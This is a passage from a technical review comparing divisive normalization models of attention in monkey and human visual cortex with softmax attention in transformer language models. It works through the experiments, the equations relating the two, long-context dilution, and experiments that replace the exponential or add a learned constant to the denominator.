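The two experiments differed in stimulus size and task. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone (2000) used patterns only 0.4 degrees wide and 1.5 to 2 degrees long in large receptive fields, and their monkeys released a lever when they saw the target. Williford and Maunsell (2006) used stimuli that filled the receptive field, and their monkeys had to make an accurate eye movement to the target, which may have narrowed their attention. The model gave results like those from 2000 when the stimulus was small and the attention field was wide. It gave results like those from 2006 when the stimulus and the attention field were both slightly larger than the region driving the neuron.

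The explanation is plausible, but these simulations are weak evidence for it. Reynolds and Heeger adjusted the parameters until the curves resembled the data and added baseline activity to reproduce the percentage increases. Nobody had measured the monkeys' attention fields, and Reynolds and Heeger described the difference in attentional strategy as speculation and called for experiments that would control it.

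The third experiment, by Martinez-Trujillo and Treue in 2002, placed two moving stimuli in the receptive field of an MT neuron. The non-preferred stimulus had a fixed contrast, and the contrast of the preferred one varied. The monkey attended to the non-preferred direction of motion, either inside the receptive field or on the other side of the screen. The effect was mainly a change in contrast gain, which follows directly from the equation. If the fixed contrast is k, the response is

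r(c) = α c / (c + gk + σ)

so attending to the non-preferred stimulus adds a constant to the denominator. With k = 0.2, σ = 0.2 and g = 2, the contrast needed for half the maximum response rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

The prediction changes if both stimuli always have the same contrast. The response is then α gc / (gc + c + σ) when the monkey attends to the preferred stimulus and α c / (c + gc + σ) when it attends to the other. The denominators are equal, so the first response is g times the second at every contrast. Reynolds and Heeger predicted response gain for this arrangement. Lee and Maunsell recorded from MT with two stimuli of equal contrast, and *A Unifying Mechanistic Model of Selective Attention in Spiking Neurons* reports that response gain described their results significantly better than contrast gain. This agreement is stronger evidence for the model than the simulations of the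 earlier recordings because the prediction does not depend on the exact width of the attention field, as long as attention separates the two stimuli.

The model explains differing findings about neurons' tuning in a similar way. McAdams and Maunsell found in 1999 that attention to a location scaled the orientation tuning curves of V4 neurons without narrowing them, whereas Spitzer, Desimone and Moran had found narrower tuning in a difficult orientation task. In the model, an attention field that favours only a location multiplies the drive equally at all orientations, so the tuning curve keeps its shape, but a field that also favours a particular feature changes the shape. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue found sharpening in MT in 2004, when monkeys attended to a direction of motion outside the receptive field.

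### Rival equations

Other researchers proposed normalization models of attention at about the same time. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, treated attention as a change in normalization alone. In their model, each stimulus has a direct input I, which reflects how well it suits the neuron, and a normalization strength N, which depends on its contrast. Leaving out an exponent that allows for nonlinear summation, the response to two stimuli is

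R = (N₁I₁ + N₂I₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

This is a weighted average, like the one Reynolds and colleagues fitted to V4 recordings in 1999. Attention to a stimulus increases its N and leaves its I unchanged. With inputs of 40 and 10 spikes per second and both strengths equal to 1, the response is 25 without attention. It rises to 30 if attention doubles N₁ and falls to 20 if attention doubles N₂.

When only one stimulus is present, N for the absent stimulus stays above zero. If that N is 0.1 and the absent stimulus's input is zero, the response to the first stimulus is 40 / 1.1 = 36.4 without attention and 80 / 2.1 = 38.1 with it. As in the 1999 model, attention therefore changes the response much less with one stimulus than with two. In Lee and Maunsell's simulation, switching attention between two stimuli in the receptive field changed the response about six times as much as switching it to or from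 a single preferred stimulus.

Lee and Maunsell describe attention differently from Reynolds and Heeger, but the algebra is similar. The attended stimulus's N appears in both the numerator and the denominator, as the attention field does. The main difference is that Lee and Maunsell's equation has no map of positions and orientations, so it does not predict what effect the size of the attention field should have. It also predicts that attention does not change a neuron's spontaneous firing, but many recordings show that it does. Lee and Maunsell considered this a minor deficiency.

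Ghose and Maunsell's 2008 model of V4 bears more directly on how completely the stronger response dominates. One of its parameters, borrowed from Britten and Heuer's work on MT, could change the equation from averaging to a winner-take-all operation. For example, responses of 40 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 25. Squaring both, averaging and taking the square root gives 29.2, and using the tenth power and tenth root gives 37.3. As the power increases further, the result approaches 40 and the weaker response loses its influence. Ghose and Maunsell concluded that a winner-take-all operation did not fit their data well.

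This result may not apply to every area. *Spatial summation in macaque parietal area 7a follows a winner-take-all rule* reports recordings from monkeys that looked at a central cross while two identical stimuli appeared briefly in a neuron's receptive field. The average population response followed the winner-take-all rule, although the monkeys were not directing attention to either stimulus. The parietal cortex lies outside the ventral stream, so stimuli that evoke an averaged response in V4 might compete more sharply elsewhere.

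### Testing the size prediction

Reynolds and Heeger's main prediction was that changing the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field should turn response gain into contrast gain. Herrmann, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2010) tested this in people in *When size matters*. To widen observers' attention, they made them uncertain about where a stimulus would appear. A separate functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) experiment confirmed that the attention field was wider with uncertainty than without it. This check makes the test much stronger than a simulation that assumes a convenient width.

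The researchers measured performance as d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as an observer discriminates better. The table shows results for four observers who saw small stimuli and a cue that attracted attention involuntarily. The cue was valid (at the target's location), neutral or invalid (elsewhere).

| Cue | Contrast for half of maximum d′ | Maximum d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.225 | 2.69 |
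| Neutral | 0.282 | 2.81 |
| Invalid | 0.321 | 2.46 |

The observers needed about 43 per cent more contrast after an invalid cue than after a valid one to reach half their maximum performance. The maximum did not consistently improve with attention, since it was highest with the neutral cue. This pattern is close to contrast gain, as the model predicts for small stimuli. Across the whole experiment, Herrmann and colleagues found contrast gain or response gain depending on the stimulus size and the relative size of the attention field. However, performance is an indirect measure of firing rates, and the figures in the table come from only four people.

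Electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through the scalp, offers a more direct measure. *manipulating attention strategy alters patterns of neural gain in human cortex* (2013) reports measurements of the brain's rhythmic response to flickering stimuli. The pattern of gain changed with how people distributed their attention, and the paper presents this as confirmation of the normalization model.

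*hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression* (Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci, 2025) tested the related prediction that the surround suppresses the centre more strongly when attention covers both. In the narrow-field example above, the attended response at full contrast is 0.67. Extending the gain of 2 to the surround lowers it to 2 / (2 + 1.6 + 0.2) = 0.53.

Ten people judged the direction of a moving striped patch, 1.5 degrees wide, inside a moving ring with an outer diameter of 12 degrees. Both had a contrast of 98 per cent. In one condition the participants attended only to the centre, and in the other they also had to judge whether the ring moved in the same direction. The experimenters measured how long the stimulus had to be visible for participants to judge the centre correctly 79 per cent of the time. Attending to both the centre and the ring increased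 this duration, so it strengthened the suppression. Activity in hMT+, the human motion area that includes MT, was consistent with this result, and the normalization model could explain both findings.

The wide condition was also harder, since participants made a second judgement after each presentation. In the fMRI experiment they answered only one question in each condition, but comparing two motions may still be harder than judging one. Both conditions also shared a baseline, the trials without a ring, which came from the blocks with narrow attention. Some of the apparent suppression may therefore reflect task difficulty.

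Results for other kinds of attention are less uniform. Herrmann, Heeger and Carrasco (2012), in *Feature-based attention enhances performance by increasing response gain*, found response gain when people attended to a feature, and *Temporal attention affects contrast response function by response gain* found the same for attention to a moment in time. For involuntary attention away from the centre of gaze, some experiments have found an effect only on contrast sensitivity, while others have also found better performance at full contrast. *Frequency-selective contrast sensitivity modulation driven by fine-tuned exogenous attention* found that involuntary attention within the central part of the visual field improved performance at full contrast. Differences in stimulus size could explain the disagreement, but an experiment would also have to establish how widely people were attending.

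### Individual neurons in V4 and V1

Averages can hide large differences between neurons. In *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*, Verhoef and Maunsell (2016) recorded from 728 V4 neurons in two monkeys. They placed two striped patches either both inside the receptive field or one inside and one just outside it, and compared responses when the monkey attended to one patch, the other patch, or the other side of the screen.

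Three indices describe each neuron. Each index is the difference between two responses divided by their sum, so zero means no difference. The selectivity index compares responses to the preferred patch alone and the other patch alone. The suppression index compares responses to the preferred patch alone and the pair. The attention index compares responses to the pair when the monkey attends to one patch with those when it attends to the other. The table shows four example neurons.

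| Position of the patches | Selectivity | Suppression | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inside | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Both inside | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One inside, one outside | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| One inside, one outside | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The last two neurons were both highly selective, but attention nearly quadrupled one's response and raised the other's by only about 17 per cent. They differed mainly in how much the outer patch suppressed them. Normalization can explain this, because a stimulus that contributes little to the pool causes little suppression for attention to amplify. Verhoef and Maunsell fitted a model in which a stimulus's contribution to the pool depends on its position, and reported that it accounted precisely for the responses to single and paired stimuli in all the attention conditions. The same rules applied inside and outside the receptive field.

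The evidence from V1 is less favourable. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* tested whether the effect of surrounding bars on neurons, which should engage normalization, corresponded to the effect of attention. Two monkeys watched for a small bright patch on a bar that was either alone or surrounded by 20 others. On some measures, the neurons most affected by the surround were also those most affected by attention. But when the researchers fitted competing equations to each neuron, most neurons were better described by equations in which attention bypassed normalization. The statistical criteria for this comparison favoured a close fit and penalised extra parameters.

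The model fails here in the area where normalization is best established, though the evidence has limits. V1 receptive fields were again too small for a test with two stimuli in one field, the condition in which normalization models of attention have been most successful. The researchers also did not measure contrast-response functions and fixed σ at 0.2 in the main analysis, although they reported that other values led to the same conclusions. A similar problem arises in V4, so the failure may not be specific to V1. The V1 paper describes work in V4 by Ghose and Maunsell in which attention acted through normalization in fewer than 40 per cent of neurons, and most likely worked by changing the strength of their inputs.

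### How much can a free attention field explain?

In Reynolds and Heeger's model, the attention field can in principle have any distribution over positions and features, so the model risks fitting too many results. A modeller can assume a wide field if an experiment finds contrast gain and a narrow one if it finds response gain. The simulations in the 2009 paper used field widths from 3 to 30 units, with a peak gain of 2 for some experiments and 5 for others. A good match obtained by choosing the field to suit the result shows that the equation can produce that result, but not that the animal attended in the assumed way.

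The equation still excludes some outcomes. A uniform gain across the pool cannot raise a fully saturated response. The ratio of responses to two stimuli of equal contrast should also stay the same as their shared contrast changes. And if experimenters measure the width of the attention field independently, as Herrmann and colleagues did, they can no longer adjust it to fit the data.

This flexibility can matter in experiments with noisy motion, where some dots move in a common direction and the rest move at random. Higher coherence means that a larger share of the dots move together. *Attention enhances stimulus representations in macaque visual cortex* found that spatial attention multiplied a given MT neuron's responses by a constant factor, whatever the stimulus's signal-to-noise ratio. The normalization equation can give this result if noise reduces the neuron's own drive but leaves the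 pooled drive about the same. *An Extended Normalization Model of Attention Accounts for Feature-Based Attentional Enhancement* tested six people who attended to a narrow or broad range of directions. The broad focus produced pure response gain, while the narrow focus also shifted the improvement in performance toward lower coherence. A simple analogy with contrast would have predicted this shift for the broad focus instead. The study explained the results with an extended version of the model, whose fitted curves accounted for an average of between 91 and 98 per cent of the variance in each condition. These fits describe the shape of people's performance, so they do not separately test the extension.

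The model also describes only the steady part of a response. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone had found no effect of attention on the initial burst of firing after a high-contrast stimulus appeared, and *Temporally evolving gain mechanisms of attention in macaque area V4* (Sani, Santandrea and colleagues, 2017) described gain mechanisms that change over time. A contrast-response function averaged over the whole response could therefore combine two different effects, and a modeller might mistake the mixture for an intermediate attention field.

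## The two equations compared term by term

Divisive normalization and softmax are both cases of the same formula:

R_i = f(E_i) / (σ + Σ_j w_ij f(E_j))

As before, E_i is the drive of unit i and σ is the semi-saturation constant. A unit is a neuron in the visual cortex or a candidate token in an attention head. The function f converts each drive into a strength, and w_ij is the weight of unit j in the normalization pool of unit i. Heeger's 1992 equation uses f(E) = Eⁿ and raises the constant to the same power, so that σ has the same units as the drive. Softmax uses f(E) = exp(E), sets σ = 0, and gives every candidate a weight of 1.

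| | Heeger (1992) | Reynolds and Heeger (2009) | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Eⁿ | Drive × attention field | exp(logit) |
| Constant | σⁿ | σ | None |
| Pool | Sum over a population | Weighted average over nearby positions and orientations | Equal sum over all candidates |

Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026), in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, compared softmax with Heeger's model in this way and concluded that softmax attention is "essentially a special case of neural competition". Their comparison covers the numerator and the sum over competitors, but not the constant that softmax lacks.

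The claim is correct for the general formula, but the formula allows almost any f, so many very different rules also fit it. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) replaces the exponential in a transformer with other positive functions, whose growth ranges from quadratic to logarithmic, and all of them are cases of the formula too. A stricter test compares softmax with the version that physiologists have fitted to neurons, which has a power law, a positive constant and a pool that weights some units more than others.

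### A power law is a softmax over logarithms

The difference between the power law and the exponential disappears if the drives are on a logarithmic scale. Any positive number is the exponential of its natural logarithm, so Eⁿ = exp(n log E). With σ = 0 and equal pool weights, this gives

E_iⁿ / Σ_j E_jⁿ = exp(n log E_i) / Σ_j exp(n log E_j)

The right-hand side is softmax with n log E_i as the logit of unit i. Gao and colleagues derive the same identity for a power operation in their attention mechanism. The identity requires positive drives, but it extends to a drive of zero as a limiting case, where the logit is minus infinity and the weight is zero. A transformer's mask excludes later tokens in the same way.

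For example, take three units with drives of 4, 2 and 1, and let n = 2. The table also shows what happens if attention doubles the drive of unit B.

| Unit | Drive | Logit | Weight | Logit with B doubled | Weight with B doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.77 | 0.76 | 2.77 | 0.485 |
| B | 2 | 1.39 | 0.19 | 2.77 | 0.485 |
| C | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The exponent n multiplies every logit, so it is an inverse temperature. With the same three drives, unit A's weight is 0.57 if n = 1, 0.94 if n = 4 and 0.999 if n = 10. An attention head similarly scales its raw dot products by 1/√d_k, which is an inverse temperature of 1/8 for keys with 64 entries.

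Multiplying a drive E by an attentional gain g adds n log g to its logit, because (gE)ⁿ = exp(n log E + n log g). In the example, this adds 2 × log 2 = 1.39 to the logit and multiplies the unit's weight relative to any rival by gⁿ = 4. The attention field in Reynolds and Heeger's model therefore corresponds to a bias on the logits. With the exponent of 1 and the peak gains of 2 and 5 in their simulations, this bias would peak at 0.69 or 1.61.

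### Drives or logarithms of drives

The identity holds only if the logit is the logarithm of the drive. Gao and colleagues instead use the drive itself as the logit. The two mappings give similar weights for drives of 4, 2 and 1, but they respond differently to a change in all the drives.

| Drives | Weights if the logit is the drive | Weights under a power law with n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 |
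| Doubled: 8, 4, 2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.002 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 |
| One added: 5, 3, 2 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 |

Softmax depends on the differences between its inputs, while the power law depends on their ratios. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) uses the first property to subtract a constant from one component of the attention scores at every position, which makes the scores easier to compare without changing the model's output.

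The ratio rule describes neurons in the visual cortex better, because contrast scales all the drives together and V1 neurons keep roughly the same relative preferences for orientation as it rises. If softmax used the drives as its logits, the preferred orientation would take a larger share of the response as contrast rose, making the neurons more selective. With a blank screen, all the drives would be zero, and since exp(0) = 1, each of N neurons would still respond at 1/N. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, that softmax cannot give a weight of exactly zero, and compare it to neurons having a high spontaneous firing rate.

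In a transformer, sensitivity to overall size can be useful. Multiplying a query by 2 doubles all its logits, so a head can concentrate its attention by producing a longer query. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Linear Attention*, showed that this fails in linear attention, a cheaper method that replaces the exponential of the dot product with a product of two separately transformed vectors, φ(q)·φ(k). Suppose that φ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling the query then doubles φ(q), and the factor of 2 cancels:

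2φ(q)·φ(k_i) / Σ_j 2φ(q)·φ(k_j) = φ(q)·φ(k_i) / Σ_j φ(q)·φ(k_j)

This insensitivity comes from the choice of f. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the competition that softmax's denominator enforces, but the weights in their proof still have a denominator and still sum to one. Dividing by a sum over competitors is therefore not enough to make a rule behave like softmax.

Whether softmax is a special case of divisive normalization depends on how the logit maps to the drive. If the logit is the drive, softmax fits the general formula but differs from the model of V1 in ways that an experimenter could measure. If the logit is the logarithm of the drive, the match is exact, but power-law normalization without a constant is then also a special case of softmax, with a particular choice of logits. A transformer's architecture does not determine which mapping is right, because the logits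 are products of matrices that the model learns, and training may or may not make them behave like logarithms of some other quantity.

In *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition*, Varma (2026) starts from softmax and proposes divisive normalization as a biologically plausible way to choose among discrete categories, such as words. The identity partly supports this proposal. If a circuit's drives are E = exp(s/n), where s is the score of each category, normalization with exponent n gives the softmax weights of the scores, provided the normalization constant is small. The circuit would still need a way to produce those exponential drives.

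### What the constant preserves

With σ = 0, the responses always sum to one, so they carry no information about the overall strength of the input. With σ above zero, the sum increases with input strength. For drives of 4, 2 and 1 with n = 2 and σ = 2, the denominator is 16 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 25, and the responses are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which sum to 0.84. Halving every drive reduces the denominator to 9.25 and the responses to 0.43, 0.11 and 0.03, which sum to 0.57. Unit A responds four times as strongly as unit B in both cases.

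The size of the constant determines how strongly competing units affect each response. *A normalization model of visual search predicts single trial human fixations* (2014) notes that a large constant dominates the denominator and makes it less dependent on local activity, while a small one leaves it dependent mainly on that activity. If σ = 20 in the example, the denominator is 421, and removing unit B changes it by less than 1 per cent. The units then respond almost independently, and each response is close to the unit's squared drive divided by 400.

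The constant σⁿ equals exp(n log σ), so in softmax it acts like one more competitor with a logit of n log σ and no output of its own. In the example with σ = 2, this logit is 1.39, and the extra competitor's share of the total is 0.16 before the drives are halved and 0.43 afterwards.

Some transformers contain such a competitor. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, refers to it as a phantom key, a key that belongs to no token and has a value fixed at zero. Evan Miller proposed the simplest version in 2023, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. This is a phantom with a logit of 0. A more flexible version adds exp(b), where b is a number that each head learns in training:

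weight of candidate j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_m))

Ordinary softmax gives three poor candidates with logits of −5 the same weights as three good ones with logits of 5. Adding 1 to the denominator makes the weights sum to 2 per cent in the first case and 99.8 per cent in the second.

In both fields the constant is the same for every input. σ is usually a fixed property of the model neuron, and b is fixed after training. Bae and colleagues regard this as a limitation in transformers, because an attention head cannot adjust the constant to the context.

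### Tuned pools and uniform pools

In the visual cortex, each neuron can have a different pool. *Cortical Divisive Normalization from Wilson-Cowan Neural Dynamics* (2019) expresses this with a matrix H, so that the response of unit i is

x_i = k_i e_i / (b_i + Σ_j H_ij e_j)

Here e_i is the energy of the unit's input and corresponds to f(E_i). Each row of H specifies how strongly the other units suppress one unit. Each unit also has its own b_i, which determines its semi-saturation, and its own k_i, which determines the range of its responses (*Appropriate kernels for Divisive Normalization explained by Wilson-Cowan equations*, 2018). Softmax is the case in which every entry of H is 1, every b_i is 0 and every k_i is 1.

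With a uniform pool, all the candidates share one denominator, so the ratio between two weights depends only on those two candidates' logits. A third candidate can reduce both weights but cannot change their ratio, whereas with a tuned pool it can even reverse which of the two weights is larger.

If units A and B have drives of 4 and 3 and suppress each other, with n = 2 and σ = 1, their responses are 16/26 = 0.62 and 9/26 = 0.35. Adding a unit C with a drive of 5, which suppresses A but lies outside B's pool, lowers A's response to 16/51 = 0.31, while B's stays at 0.35 and is now the larger. In softmax, A's weight would stay 16/9 times B's however strong C became.

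This difference matters in the visual cortex because suppression depends on where a stimulus is and what it looks like. Verhoef and Maunsell had to let contributions to the pool vary with position to account for their V4 recordings. The 2014 visual search model mentioned above normalizes each location separately, dividing by the sum of all inputs there. A cluttered part of the image with strong activity of every kind therefore has a large denominator, and it attracts the eyes only if it matches the target strongly enough to compensate.

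Transformers can also restrict the pool. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two language models in which layers that attend to the full context alternate with layers that limit each token to a window of 128 tokens. But the window depends on the query's position, and all candidates inside it still share a single denominator, so the reversal in the example cannot occur within one attention head.

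### Dilution in long contexts

Because softmax sums over the whole context, its denominator grows with the number of tokens. Suppose that one relevant token has a logit of 5 and each of N irrelevant tokens has a logit of 0. The weight of the relevant token is

exp(5) / (exp(5) + N)

where exp(5) is about 148. The weight is 0.60 if N = 100 and 0.015 if N = 10,000. In both cases the relevant token has 148 times the weight of any single irrelevant one, but 10,000 of them together take 98.5 per cent of the total. To keep a weight of 0.60, the relevant token's lead would have to grow by log 100 = 4.6, to 9.6.

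This problem is smaller for a neuron with a local pool. If only 100 of the 10,000 distractors fall within its pool, the response stays at 0.60. Reynolds and Heeger's pool is also a weighted average, so suppression depends on how densely the distractors fill the pool and how strongly they drive it. It does not rise without limit as the visual scene expands.

Dilution affects a transformer even before training. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, pointed out that the logits are normally close to zero then, so each head outputs roughly the mean of all the values. The standard deviation of the mean of N independent random values shrinks as 1/√N. The original transformer design adds this output to the token's existing vector before rescaling, so the surrounding context has less influence in a long sequence than in a short one.

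One remedy is to multiply the logits by log N, so that the inverse temperature increases with the context length N. If the lead is 5 against 100 distractors, it becomes 10 against 10,000, and the weight rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.69. In the power law, this corresponds to an exponent that increases with the number of competitors.

Gao and colleagues tested several attention rules on contexts longer than any in training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and measured the validation loss. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token in new text. A reduction of 0.01 means this probability is about 1 per cent higher on average. The sigmoid function in the table converts each logit into a number between 0 and 1.

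| Attention rule | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.19 | 4.17 | 5.45 | 6.28 |
| Softmax with a length-dependent temperature | 3.17 | 4.09 | 5.46 | 6.44 |
| Sigmoid without a denominator | 3.19 | 6.58 | 8.47 | 9.59 |
| Sigmoid divided by the sum over all tokens | 3.18 | 4.35 | 5.55 | 6.18 |

Removing the denominator from the sigmoid makes almost no difference at the training length, but performance then deteriorates much more in longer contexts. Without the denominator, the total weight can change with the number of tokens. The length-dependent temperature helps a little at 2,000 tokens and not at all at 8,000, so dilution is probably not the main reason for softmax's decline.

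A retrieval test, in which the model had to find a passkey at a random position in a long text, suggests the same. With softmax, the model succeeded in 64 per cent of trials at the training length and in none at 1,500 tokens or more. Making the context 1.5 times as long can reduce the weight in the formula above by at most a third, so dilution by equally irrelevant tokens cannot cause this drop on its own. Longer texts also contain distances between tokens that never occurred in training, which may give some irrelevant tokens unusually high logits. But the weighting rule matters too, because a version with a second sharpening stage and the same position encoding still succeeded in 45 per cent of trials at 1,500 tokens.

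### Replacing the exponential

The choice of f determines how much extra weight a candidate gets from a lead in the logits. The table shows the strongest candidate's weight under each of the four functions in *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures*, for three sets of logits.

| f(s) for s ≥ 0 | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 8, 4, 0 | Logit 5 against a hundred 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
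| exp(s) | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| (s + 1)² | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| s + 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| log(1 + s) + 1 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The exponential and the quadratic function give similar weights when the logits are close together. With larger differences or many distractors, the exponential is much more selective. A model can compensate to some extent by learning larger logits, so these numbers are not enough to predict which function will work better after training.

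Gao and colleagues' experiments address that question. They first removed the exponential, the denominator or both, using the same 124-million-parameter models and about 10 billion tokens of training text. When they removed only the exponential, the scores could be negative, so the denominator was the sum of their absolute values.

| Exponential | Denominator | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.414 |
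| No | Yes | 3.330 |
| Yes | No | 3.247 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.191 |

Gao and colleagues describe the denominator as central to softmax's performance. Their figures support this for long contexts, but at the training length the exponential matters more. Removing the exponential from the full model raised the loss by 0.139, while removing the denominator raised it by 0.056. The sign of the weights seems unimportant. Multiplying all the softmax weights by −1 changed the loss by only 0.0004, presumably because the model can learn values with the opposite sign.

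They then kept the denominator and tried other functions in place of the exponential:

| Function | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Softplus, log(1 + exp(s)) | 3.1901 |
| Exponential | 3.1911 |
| Sigmoid | 3.2000 |
| ReLU | 3.2006 |
| ReLU squared | 3.2494 |

Softplus is close to the exponential for negative logits and to a straight line for large positive ones. Its tiny advantage may be due to chance. At the same model size, Wang compared attention variants using three training runs each, and the standard errors of the differences ranged from 0.0006 to 0.0025. The gap of 0.058 between the exponential and ReLU squared is far larger than these errors.

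ReLU squared is closest in shape to the neural models, with a threshold followed by a power law with n = 2, yet it did worst of the eight functions in the experiment. Gao and colleagues attribute the ReLU family's poor results to tokens that receive a weight of exactly zero, because these tokens then get no training signal that could restore them. This can't be the whole explanation, since plain ReLU also produces zeros and its loss is only 0.01 above the exponential's.

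The result also does not contradict the identity between softmax and the power law. The model in this experiment squares the logit s itself, whereas under the identity it would square exp(s/2) and give the same results as softmax. The experiment therefore shows only that treating the match between query and key as a drive works badly.

Functions that grow more slowly than the exponential could still have an advantage in training. Suppose a head has two candidates, with logits of 10 and 0. The softmax weight of the stronger one is 0.99995, and its derivative with respect to its own logit is 0.00005. With softplus the weight is 0.94 and the derivative is 0.006, more than a hundred times larger, so the model can still correct a confident mistake. Gao and colleagues use this to explain why their second sharpening stage, at its strongest setting, worked with softplus but raised the loss to 5.39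 with softmax. Without that stage, the difference in gradients did not clearly affect the loss.

*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) replaces the exponential with a polynomial in its image models. It computes (z + 1)⁴, where the score z is the scaled dot product of query and key, and divides each result by the sum of the results. The fourth power was a compromise between expressiveness and numerical stability. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, it gives weights of 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01, a sharper distribution than softmax produces. But an even power also gives large weights to strong mismatches. A score of −3 gets the same weight as a score of 1, because (−2)⁴ and 2⁴ are both 16, so the model has to learn to avoid large negative scores or make use of them.

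Some polynomial methods remove the competition between tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes one by Saratchandran and colleagues (2024), which raises each score to a power and scales the result according to sequence length, so one token's score has no effect on another token's weight. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one. The method therefore resembles divisive normalization only in its use of a power law.

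*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) replaced the softmax denominator in language models based on Llama 2 with either a learned gate or a vector norm, which measures the length of a vector. With the norm, the training curve matched that of ordinary softmax precisely, while the gate did slightly worse. This suggests that a model needs something to control the scale of the output, but not necessarily the sum of the exponentials.

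Richter and Wattenhofer had already replaced softmax in 2020 with an operation that subtracts the mean of the logits and divides by a measure of their spread, which allows negative weights. They tested small models on an artificial task, picking out the smallest, first or largest number in a sequence of 128, depending on the numbers it contained. Every architecture learned the task with some settings, but those with softmax did so over a narrower range of model sizes and learning rates. The result shows that softmax is not essential for this kind of selection. It does not favour divisive normalization as a replacement, however, because, as *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) notes, subtracting a mean is common in machine learning, whereas divisive normalization only divides.

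On this evidence, the exact form of f matters little at the context lengths used in training, as long as the function is nonlinear and something controls the scale. Several functions come within 0.01 of softmax's loss. The form matters more in longer contexts, where small differences in weight add up over thousands of tokens. But Gao and colleagues tested models with at most 355 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems have, and caution that their results are not a large-scale validation.

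### Adding a constant to the denominator

Experiments with a learned constant give mixed results. Wang trained models of four sizes from scratch on educational web text, with three training runs for each variant. The variants differed only in their attention mechanism. The table shows how much the learned constant reduced validation loss compared with plain softmax.

| Parameters | Reduction in loss | Standard error |
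|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0033 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0003 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0025 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0084 |

The constant raised the probability of the correct token at every model size, but by at most about 2 per cent, and for the largest models the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Larger models nevertheless used the constant more, with a higher average share of attention on the phantom. The constant probably did not clearly improve their predictions because models without it learn a substitute, usually by directing unwanted attention to the first token and giving that token a small value vector.

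Bae and colleagues tested the same kind of constant in larger models, as a baseline for their own method. They trained the models on 20 billion tokens to imitate larger language models. The table includes perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on C4, a separate collection of web text, and average accuracy on six tests of common-sense reasoning.

| Parameters | Constant | Training loss | Perplexity on C4 | Accuracy |
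|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | No | 2.82 | 71.7 | 50.6% |
| 0.5 billion | Yes | 2.83 | 81.5 | 50.8% |
| 1 billion | No | 2.73 | 61.9 | 56.7% |
| 1 billion | Yes | 2.73 | 68.3 | 56.7% |
| 3 billion | No | 2.65 | 44.9 | 60.8% |
| 3 billion | Yes | 2.65 | 48.5 | 61.6% |

The training loss was almost the same with and without the constant. Accuracy was equal or slightly higher with it, but perplexity on C4 was 8 to 14 per cent worse. These results disagree with Wang's, although the two experiments differ in model size, training method and test data. Neither experiment showed a large benefit from the constant in a standard transformer.

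Developers have still adopted it. In the gpt-oss models, which have about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, every attention head has a learned constant, which OpenAI says allows the head to attend to no tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, says the constant needs the fewest parameters of any method of its kind, since it adds only one number per head.

Like gpt-oss, the language model MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, combines layers restricted to a short window with layers that have access to the full context. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the learned constant, stating that it dramatically improved models of this hybrid type, which then matched or surpassed models with full access in every layer.

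Dilution may explain why the constant is more useful with short windows. A phantom with a logit of 3 takes 17 per cent of the weight when it competes with 100 irrelevant tokens with logits of 0, but only 0.2 per cent when it competes with 10,000. In a long context, a head can abstain only if it learns a much larger constant or gives irrelevant tokens strongly negative logits. A short window limits the number of competitors, as a local pool does in the visual cortex, so a moderate constant can have an effect. A short window is also more likely to contain nothing relevant to the query, and a head without a constant would then have to average irrelevant values.

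## What sets the bias and what is passed on

Systems that use the same division can differ in where the drives or logits come from and what happens to the result. In the neural models, an attentional bias comes from outside the competition, whereas in an attention head it comes from the tokens themselves.

### Template and query

The attentional template in biased competition and the query in a transformer both describe what is currently relevant, and each gives an advantage to the candidates that match it.

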